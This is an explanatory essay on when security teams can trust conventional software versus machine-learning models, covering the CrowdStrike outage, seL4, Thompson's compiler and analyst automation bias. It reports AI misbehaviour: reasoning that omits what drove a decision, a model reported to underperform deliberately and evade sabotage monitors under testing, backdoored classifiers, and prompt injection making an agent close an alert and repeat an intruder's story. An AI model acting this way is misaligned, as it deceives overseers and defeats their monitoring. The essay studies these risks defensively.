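A scripted playbook can disable a stolen account within a second, at any hour, without machine learning. Organisations mostly let such software run without supervision. Nobody at the hospital reviews each connection the firewall allows, so the hospital trusts its firewall by Taddeo and colleagues' definition.

### The usual grounds for trust

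A playbook might disable any account that fails to log in 20 times within a minute. That rule is a specification, a statement of what the program should do, so a tester can check the program against it. If the playbook ignores 19 failures and acts on 20 today, it will do the same tomorrow unless someone changes it.

A programmer who doubts the playbook can read the code and find the line that counts failures. If that line wrongly resets the count at midnight, she can correct it without changing anything else. A classifier's supplier can't fix one error in isolation like this, because retraining can change many other decisions.

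Conventional software also has a public record of flaws. Researchers and suppliers register flaws in a numbered list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so the hospital can look up known flaws in its remote-access tool and see whether fixes exist. The record is incomplete. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) notes that cloud providers often fix flaws that AI has found in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

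### What a mathematical proof covers

In rare cases, developers have proved that a program is correct. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access. Its developers proved that the C code behaves exactly as its specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, not just those that somebody has tested, and a computer has checked every step.

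For some versions of seL4, the proof also covers the machine code that the processor runs and the system's security. It shows that one program can't alter another's data, block its access to resources or read its information without authorisation. If the hospital ran a detector and a log viewer on a correctly configured seL4 system, an intruder who took over the viewer couldn't use it to tamper with the detector.

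seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009. They have found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and in every kind of code that the proof leaves out. Much the same people wrote the verified and unverified code, so the difference probably owes more to the proof than to their skill.

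The proof depends on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. It assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, that the hardware works, and that nobody has tampered with it. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The specification may not be what users wanted, which is one reason the developers still run tests.

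Nobody can prove that a detector catches intruders, whether it uses fixed rules or a classifier, because there is no complete specification of an intrusion. A developer could prove that a rule fires whenever a contractor account uses an administration tool at night, but not that every intruder will work at night.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Most security software comes with no proof that it works correctly. On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The company's product, Falcon, uses a program called a sensor to watch for attacks on each customer's machine. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

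CrowdStrike can send new detection rules to its Falcon sensor over the internet without changing the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as separate from Falcon's machine-learning models. Engineers write the rules as patterns, which the sensor compares with activity on the machine.

In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The file defining this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. No step in building the software compared the two numbers.

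Testing didn't reveal the mismatch because every test put a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The 12 automated test cases and a separate stress test all passed. The first few rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there and worked normally.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required something specific in the 21st field. A validation program had compared the rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved them. CrowdStrike had tested an earlier rule of this type in the sensor, but not the new ones.

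When a customer's sensor applied the new rule, it tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. The code had no bounds check to confirm that the item existed, so the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had released the update to all customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one machine in a thousand and stopped when those crashed, the number would have been about 8,500.

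Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, and six airlines together lost about $860 million. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, published the estimate only five days after the crash. The estimate leaves out public bodies, smaller firms and companies outside the US, so the worldwide loss was presumably larger. Insurers paid for only part of the loss. Another firm, CyberCube, estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

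The failure involved no machine learning and no attacker. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), an outside review confirmed that attackers couldn't have exploited the bug.

Having a specification didn't prevent the crash. It called for 21 inputs, and the validation program followed it, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's engineers could read the code, but evidently nobody checked the number of inputs against the specification. Repeatable behaviour made things worse, because the unsuitable tests passed every time and then the same rule crashed machines all over the world.

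These properties were much more useful after the crash. The engineers traced it to particular lines of code and added the missing bounds check on 25 July. Two days later, CrowdStrike's build tools began checking for mismatched fields, and the company used this check to confirm that no other type of rule had the same fault. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

### Security products as a way in

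Attackers couldn't exploit CrowdStrike's bug, but they do exploit many other flaws in security products. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the supplier has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, including 21 in security and networking products. Common causes included missing input checks and incomplete permission checks, both of which developers know how to prevent.

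Many of these products face the internet and have wide access to the network behind them, which makes them attractive targets. Firewalls, and the gateways through which staff connect from home, often can't run the tools that would detect an intruder on a laptop. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a malicious program installed on such equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in equipment at the edge of networks, and think this is probably an undercount because the equipment often can't run detection tools.

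Patches often arrive too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that exploitation began on average seven days before a patch was available. The estimate is based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A few very early attacks could skew the average, so it doesn't show that most flaws were exploited before a patch existed.

Even when a patch exists, organisations may not install it. According to the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches, as reported by SecurityWeek (2026), organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch fully rose from 32 to 43 days.

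Exploiting software flaws is now a leading way to break into networks. Attackers got in this way in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, and in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Both figures cover all kinds of software, so the share that began with a security product is smaller. SecurityWeek reports that in the previous year's Verizon study, edge devices and home-working gateways made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited a flaw, up from 3%.

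These counts show that buying a security product can give attackers another way in, and the hospital should weigh that risk against the attacks the product stops. The counts are not evidence that an average security product has more flaws than other software.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading a program's source code can't establish that the program is safe. His example was a compiler, which translates source code that people can read into machine code that a processor runs.

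Ken Thompson altered a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new copy. He could then compile this version once, install it and delete the alterations from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program would be clean, but every compiler built with the installed one would still add the secret password to the login program.

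Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out trusting almost all software, since few organisations write their own compilers and even fewer make their own processors. The argument that nobody should trust AI because hidden failures are always possible has the same weakness. An attacker would also have to get into the compiler, which is much harder than sending a phishing email.

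Computer scientists have since worked out a countermeasure that uses a second, unrelated compiler. A programmer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final output should match it byte for byte. For supported versions of seL4, the developers instead prove that the machine code matches the C code, so they don't need to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the hardware.

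A classifier with a backdoor resembles Thompson's compiler, because the program that trained it can be clean while the backdoor is in weights that nobody can interpret. Training usually involves random choices, so two untampered runs on the same data can give different weights. This makes it harder to detect tampering by comparing two copies of a classifier than by comparing two copies of a compiler.

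### AI that finds flaws in bulk

Until recently, most code that was open to inspection went largely unread, because experts read code slowly. AI has made this work much faster. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to the model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

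The company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent firms checked 1,752 of the resulting reports and confirmed 90.6%, according to Techzine. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) disputes that Mythos is better at this than other models and objects that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

Data from outside Anthropic also show the general increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of vulnerability discovery. Help Net Security reports that the data behind it show monthly disclosures rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

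Many of these flaws must have existed for years before anyone found them. A product with few published flaws might have been well made, or researchers might not have examined it closely, so a low count was weaker evidence of safety than buyers may have assumed.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws researchers find, 0.23% of this year's disclosures according to Google. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports about 1.4%, a figure from the security company VulnCheck, which may count differently. But attackers can act quickly on a useful flaw. An AI research agent found one that let attackers run commands without logging in to BeyondTrust's remote-access software, the kind of tool the hospital's contractor might use. Help Net Security reports that one group exploited the flaw within four days of its publication and five more did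 so within seven.

Fixing flaws is now much slower than finding them. Five months into Anthropic's project, VulnCheck reviewed the company's published record and found that developers had fixed 202 of the reported flaws, or 0.8%. Only 9.8% had reached the software's maintainers. Well-staffed teams can do better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

Hurried patches are also risky, as the CrowdStrike update showed. Hendrix and Faler mention outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggest that the rush to patch is breaking things. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines, according to Clubic. It now wants organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already exploiting and with machines reachable from the internet.

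For now, AI makes conventional software look worse, because it reveals flaws faster than people can repair them. In the longer run it should favour conventional software, because developers can permanently remove a flaw once they know about it. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes how teams from nine public bodies spent a month using AI to search their published code for flaws. They made 407 findings, some of which they already knew about, and fixed every critical weakness among them. The models cost £13,000 to use, or about £32 per finding, before staff time.

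A model that finds a flaw may be as opaque as any classifier, but people don't have to trust it, because a programmer can read the line it points to and try the attack. In the UK trial, one team had a person check every line that its agents reported. Such checking takes time, and in January 2026 the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports because AI-generated ones were overwhelming his team. If a model finds no flaws, the code may still contain some, and the programmer has no reported line to check.

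### Which grounds apply to learned models?

| Ground for trust | Conventional software in practice | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Often exists, but the code may not follow it | None for what counts as an attack; possible for permitted actions |
| Repeatable behaviour | Usually | Usually for a frozen classifier; often not for an agent |
| Inspectable code | The supplier can read it; customers often can't | People can read the weights but can't interpret them |
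| Local patches | Possible, but often late or not installed | Not possible for the model itself |
| Public record of flaws | Large but incomplete | Mainly covers the software around the model |
| Mathematical proof | Rare, and for small programs | Only for narrow properties, such as certified robustness |

Conventional software therefore has an advantage on every row, though a smaller one than its reputation suggests. A SOC also can't avoid conventional software by using a model, because every model runs inside ordinary programs and is exposed to their flaws. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software, including the frameworks that connect agents to their tools. When CrowdStrike's update crashed a machine, the machine-learning models in the CrowdStrike sensor stopped working too.

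Staged rollout, the precaution that would have helped most in July 2024, can also be used for machine-learning models. A supplier can send a new classifier to a few customers first, watch what happens and return to the old version if something goes wrong, all without understanding how the classifier works. This works well for crashes and sudden increases in false alarms, which customers notice, but a classifier that misses more attacks than its predecessor could pass through every stage unnoticed.

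People who contrast dependable software with unpredictable AI often compare the best software with the AI in use today. Few organisations could replace their classifier with something like seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. A hospital's alternative is probably a commercial product whose code it can't read and whose patches it installs weeks late. The hospital relies on the supplier to write a sound specification, inspect the code and test each update, as CrowdStrike's customers did before a faulty update crashed millions of their machines in July 2024.

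Even compared with real software, though, learned models have a serious disadvantage after a failure. Within 18 days of the crash, CrowdStrike had published an explanation of the cause that other engineers could follow, and had checked its other rules for the same mistake. If the hospital's classifier labels the contractor's 02:40 login harmless, its supplier can add that login to the training data but can't list the other attacks the classifier would miss for the same reason.

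## Does it matter that nobody can explain the system's decisions?

Some security staff avoid machine learning because they can't explain its output. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, surveyed 14 people at banks and consultancies. Eight reported using AI for threat intelligence only infrequently because of concerns about interpretability and assurance. The sample is tiny, but the concern is understandable, because banks have to justify their security tools' actions to internal reviewers and external auditors. Researchers disagree about whether the lack of an explanation is a good reason not to use a system.

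### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for such decisions, developers should build interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how they reach a result, instead of building opaque models and then trying to explain them. The three-part login score described earlier is an interpretable model. An analyst can see that the 02:40 login raised an alert because the address was new, the hour was odd and the account rarely used the server. She can also see that the score doesn't include whether the contractor had a job booked, so she knows to check that herself.

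An explanation added afterwards is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If it matched the opaque model everywhere, the hospital wouldn't need the opaque model. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the analyst doesn't know where. Even when the two models give the same answers, they may reach them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to it and concluded that it depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

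Backdoors make this problem worse. An explanatory model fitted to a million ordinary logins could match the classifier's decision on every one and still contain no trace of the trigger. If an intruder then used the trigger, the explanation for passing the login would be an ordinary one, such as a familiar account.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, she finds little difference in performance between simple and complex models. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, but three short rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved performance much more by interpreting the results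 and correcting the data.

She says she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model, but her experience is in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Login records look a lot like her data, but the raw contents of a program or an email don't come as a short list of meaningful features. An agent built on a language model isn't interpretable in her sense.

The rarity of attacks creates another difficulty. One method that Rudin describes searches for the model that minimises

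$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

where size can be the number of rules and *λ* is the price of each rule. If *λ* is 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of all examples to earn its place. In a network with 10 attacks among a million events, a rule that caught all ten without a single false alarm would correct only 0.001%, so the method would leave it out. A supplier can fix this by giving misses more weight, but each miss would have to count more than 1,000 times as much as a false alarm before even this perfect rule was worth including. When someone shortens a model to make it readable, the rules for unusual attacks are likely to go first.

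Rudin proposes that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report how accurately interpretable models do the same job. A hospital could ask its supplier for this comparison without waiting for a law. If an interpretable model catches as many attacks at the same false-positive rate, the hospital has little reason to buy the opaque one.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

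One reply is that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors can justify using these treatments because there is evidence that they work. Relying on convincing explanations, meanwhile, has harmed patients. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. On this view, refusing an accurate system because it is opaque leads to avoidable deaths. Hospitals should instead test it on a specific task, compare it with current practice, and allow it only for that task.

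In one well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. People who favour readable models point out that a doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. People who defend opaque models reply that the network was right about patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested it on. A SOC could make a similar mistake with a classifier trained on analysts' past verdicts. The classifier may be very good at predicting which alerts analysts would close, but some of the alerts they closed were attacks.

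The medical argument is weaker in security. A trial on 10,000 patients is good evidence of how the next patient will respond, because diseases mostly don't adapt to the trial, although bacteria do become resistant to antibiotics. Intruders change their methods as soon as the old ones stop working. Doctors also tend to find out when a treatment has failed, whereas a missed attack can stay hidden for months. Still, a readable model needs testing just as much as an opaque one. Anyone can understand the three-part login score, but nobody can tell from reading it what share of real intruders would set off an alert.

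Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to compare when people have to act on the output. Suppose two detectors each raise 600 alarms a day, and the analysts have a combined 40 hours a day to read them. The opaque detector flags 95% of attacks, but each alarm takes eight minutes to read because the analyst has to work out what might be wrong. The readable detector flags 90% of attacks, and each alarm takes four minutes. The analysts can read all 600 of its alarms, but only 300 of the opaque detector's. If they choose those 300 at random, they will see about 48% of the attacks with the opaque detector and 90% with the readable one.

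### Are people held to a lower standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because those critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An analyst who closes the 02:40 alert may say that contractors often work at night, but perhaps she acted on a hunch and thought of the reason afterwards without realising it. If the hospital accepts her explanation, it is hard to see why it should reject a classifier whose explanations are no worse.

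There is some evidence that people judge algorithms and human decision-makers differently. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think algorithms bother people more because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. People can also be satisfied with very poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue if the stranger added "because I have to make copies".

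Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans are opaque but argues that their opacity is safer. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect even from a stranger. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes. A human analyst may be careless or biased, but she won't start approving every login from a machine whose name contains a certain string, as an AI system might.

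This is a good reason to worry about strange failures, but humans aren't always better on stability and uniformity. A frozen classifier will give the same verdict on the same login next month, while a tired analyst might not. Uniformity can also be a weakness for defenders, as with the 100 hospitals running the same classifier. Hill's argument works best if "uniform" means that people make familiar kinds of mistakes, rather than the same ones.

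Another answer is that people can redesign software, so they have a reason to ask how it works as well as what reasons can be given for its decisions. Before a Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people, its stability software repeatedly pushed the nose down because its data showed the nose too high. A pilot might give that sort of reason, but engineers couldn't work out from it what to change. They needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which had failed. From that they could also tell that other aircraft of the type were at risk.

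Banning all opaque systems while employing people, whose decisions are also opaque, would be a double standard. But the lack of an explanation is still harmful, because engineers need to know how a system failed to find out where else it will fail.

### Explanations when there is an opponent

Opacity can leave the hospital unable to tell an ordinary error from an attack, as Taddeo and colleagues warn, and the right response depends on which it was. If the classifier passed the contractor's login because of an ordinary error, the supplier needs more training data. If the intruder adjusted the login to evade the classifier, the hospital should look for other activity adjusted in the same way. If someone planted a backdoor, the hospital has to stop using the model and recheck everything the model has closed, and the supplier has to warn its other customers.

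The supplier can check for a backdoor without understanding the model if it has kept the login record and the exact version of the classifier. It can change one feature of the login at a time and recompute the score. With 1,000 features and one alternative value for each, that takes 1,000 runs, and trying every pair takes another 499,500, which is still manageable. If renaming the machine turns a pass into an alert, the supplier should suspect a backdoor, because the name shouldn't matter. This is much easier than searching for an unknown trigger, since the supplier already has an input that contains it. But the test can miss a trigger that combines many features, and it can't find triggers that aren't in this login.

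This test also can't distinguish evasion from honest error. If the intruder logged in at 14:00 and the supplier changed the time to 02:40, the score would go up, as it should. The classifier worked normally, and only the intruder knows whether he chose the afternoon to fool it. A fully readable model wouldn't settle this either, but it would show how far the failure extends. With the three-part score, the hospital can see that any afternoon login will pass, whatever the address and server, whereas with an opaque classifier it can only test more examples.

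An explanation that helps the hospital can also help an intruder. Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, describe the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. A bank might tell a loan applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. For the 02:40 login, the explanation might be that the same login during working hours would not have raised an alert. An intruder trying to evade detection looks for almost the same kind of change, but the changed login must still serve the intruder's purpose.

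Rudin doubts that secrecy is a good defence against gaming. She argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that attempts to game a good one would improve the thing it measures. Someone who pays off debts to raise her credit score, for example, becomes a safer borrower. But an intruder who waits until the afternoon is just as dangerous as before. Rudin's point applies better to security when the rule is hard to game. If contractors must confirm each login with a physical key, the hospital can disclose that rule with little added risk, because an intruder would still need to steal the key.

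A hospital can show its detector's explanations only to its own analysts, because it doesn't owe intruders an explanation the way a bank may owe one to a loan applicant. That keeps the explanations from most outsiders, though not from someone who buys the same product or has already broken into the security operations centre. Secrecy also slows evasion rather than preventing it. For most defenders, the benefit of knowing how a detector fails probably outweighs the help a leaked explanation gives an intruder.

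### What language models write about their reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This can explain a decision only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two common failures, in which the reasoning includes things that played no part in the decision or leaves out something that did.

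Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained specifically to reason mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. These models are still more faithful than ones without such training. In a SOC, the hint could be a note on the contractor's account that reads "trusted supplier". An agent might close the alert because of the note but write a report that mentions only the hour and the address.

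Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments that removed the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless text. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may not have needed it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), some reasoning is "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The paper also notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. If that holds for security work, an agent's account of a complicated investigation is more informative than its account of an alert it could have closed immediately. The hint experiments typically use multiple-choice questions, though, so the 20% figure can't be applied directly to alerts.

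A SOC can run a similar test on its own cases. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factors a model named as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the hospital's agent closed the 02:40 alert and wrote that the deciding factor was a job booked for that night. An engineer can delete the booking from a copy of the records and rerun the agent several times, because its answers vary. If it still closes the alert, the booking wasn't decisive.

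Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without the monitors catching it.

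These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol and resists prompt injection better. All of this is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, but it has little reason to invent the unfavourable findings. The worry for a SOC is that an intruder's injected text could similarly instruct the agent to close an alert and keep any sign of this out of its reasoning. OpenAI's results don't establish that this would work, but they suggest that a SOC shouldn't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing interfered with the agent. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

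Future designs could make matters worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass a model's internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

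### Checking the result instead

An analyst often doesn't need to know how an agent reached its conclusion, because she can check the conclusion. If the agent reports that the contractor's account started a remote-administration tool on the scan server at 02:43 and cites the log entry, she can open the log and see whether the entry is there, whatever happened inside the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors. An agent's citations can also leave things out. Every entry it cites may be genuine, while one it omitted shows the intruder copying patient records. An attacker may also have written part of a genuine entry, such as a username or a file name.

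How much a check can establish depends on the task:

| Task | What an analyst can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating an alert | Whether the cited entries show the activity | Little, because an investigation follows |
| Tracing how an intruder got in | Whether the records support each step | Whether there was another way in |
| Finding a flaw in software | Whether an attack on the flaw works | Whether the model missed other flaws |
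| Writing a detection rule | What the rule flags in past logs | How it will do against new attacks |
| Closing an alert | Whether the innocent explanation is true | Whether something malicious happened as well |
| Ranking alerts | Very little about any single alert | Whether an attack is near the bottom |
| Disconnecting a machine within seconds | Nothing until afterwards | Whether the action was justified |

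Checking works best when the system reports a finding, since one record can be enough to confirm it. Closing an alert usually means concluding that there was nothing to find, and an analyst would have to repeat much of the investigation to confirm that. Some dismissals are easier to check, because she can look up the hospital's own vulnerability scanner or ring the contractor about a booked job. A security operations centre could let its agent recommend closing an alert only when the agent can cite similar evidence of a harmless cause, from a source the intruder is unlikely to control.

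That would leave many alerts open. Even at one minute each, checking the evidence for 2,000 alerts a day takes 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour shifts. For the dismissals nobody has time to check, and for rankings and raw scores, the hospital can only measure how often the system is wrong across many cases.

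## Does human review make an opaque system safe enough?

A hospital that can't follow its agent's reasoning can still have an analyst review the agent's verdicts, but this protects the hospital only if the analyst notices the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the analyst less likely to notice them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

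### An experiment with planted mistakes

The best experiment on automation bias in security work comes from Microsoft, which sells the phishing-triage agent tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts from outside the company each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 56 analysts to see the agent's verdicts and reasons, and 52 to work without them on emails in random order. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

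The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to add mistakes. In each analyst's queue, he changed the agent's verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a plausible reason. He also planted one false "malicious" verdict.

| Email and agent's verdict | Correct judgements by analysts who saw the verdict | Correct judgements by analysts without the agent |
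|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, agent right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 46% | 52% |

Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without the agent. "Malicious" verdicts, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference. The analysts apparently treated them as a reason to look more closely, since they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without the agent did.

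The analysts had reason to defer to the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. On average, seeing the verdicts spared each analyst about four false alarms (21% of 19 harmless emails) but led to 0.29 more missed attacks. Their pay depended partly on a score that gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so deferring gained them about 4.0 points and lost them about 1.2. But a missed attack on a hospital can do far more harm than four false alarms, and an intruder who has learned how to get a "not malicious" verdict will make sure his email gets one of the 5% that are wrong.

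Real mistakes might be harder to catch than these. Bono planted them on emails the agent had judged correctly, so the signs of an attack were detectable. An email that really fools the agent is probably better disguised and may fool the analyst too. But the analysts were using the agent for the first time, and people who have seen it fail might check it more carefully.

### How general is the problem?

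*Trusting the Tool* cites a review that found the same kind of error in medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with help from AI. Right advice led them to correct a mistake 29 times, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (7%). Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't comparable with Bono's 46%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right.

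Some of the evidence for automation bias is weaker than it looks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that observed it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had little reason to check the AI's advice, while the other four all tested experts on tasks like their normal work. This objection applies less to Bono's trial, in which professionals did a realistic task and earned more for accuracy, though also for speed.

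The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An analyst can agree with a system's dismissal of an alert in one click, but disagreeing means opening an investigation.

General scepticism about AI isn't much protection. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% of practitioners in Bromiley's survey reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, but an analyst can't use that figure to decide which of today's verdicts to doubt.

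Attackers can also exploit the reviewer's trust. An agent misled by a prompt injection, such as the fake maintenance note, may repeat the intruder's cover story to the analyst as its own reason for closing the 02:40 alert. Researchers have hardly studied attacks that mislead both an agent and its reviewer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan, in *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people using it.

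*Trusting the Tool* mentions that, in other settings, people have relied on AI less blindly when they had to decide before seeing its answer, or when checking the answer was much easier than doing the task themselves. Simply adding an explanation can make over-reliance worse.

### Do AI assistants make analysts better?

Analysts also use AI to summarise incidents, explain scripts and suggest responses. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's early trials of its assistant, Security Copilot. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had the assistant, and everyone did the same four tasks. Novices with Copilot were 44% more accurate and 26% faster, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* covers another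 trial, with 147 experienced professionals. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* gives headline gains of 7% in accuracy and 22% in speed, which probably come from the professionals.

Ndichu and colleagues point out that the vendor evaluated its own product, that the trial was unblinded, and that nobody has independently replicated it. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the assistant used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

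Microsoft has since reported larger gains in other trials of its products. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators using Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested 162 administrators of accounts and access rules, and found that accuracy rose by 48% and time fell by 43%. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) studied live use and found that organisations adopting Copilot cut the average time to resolve an incident by 30%. That study wasn't a randomised trial, so the adopters may have improved for other reasons. None of these averages shows what people do when the assistant is wrong, which is what matters for review.

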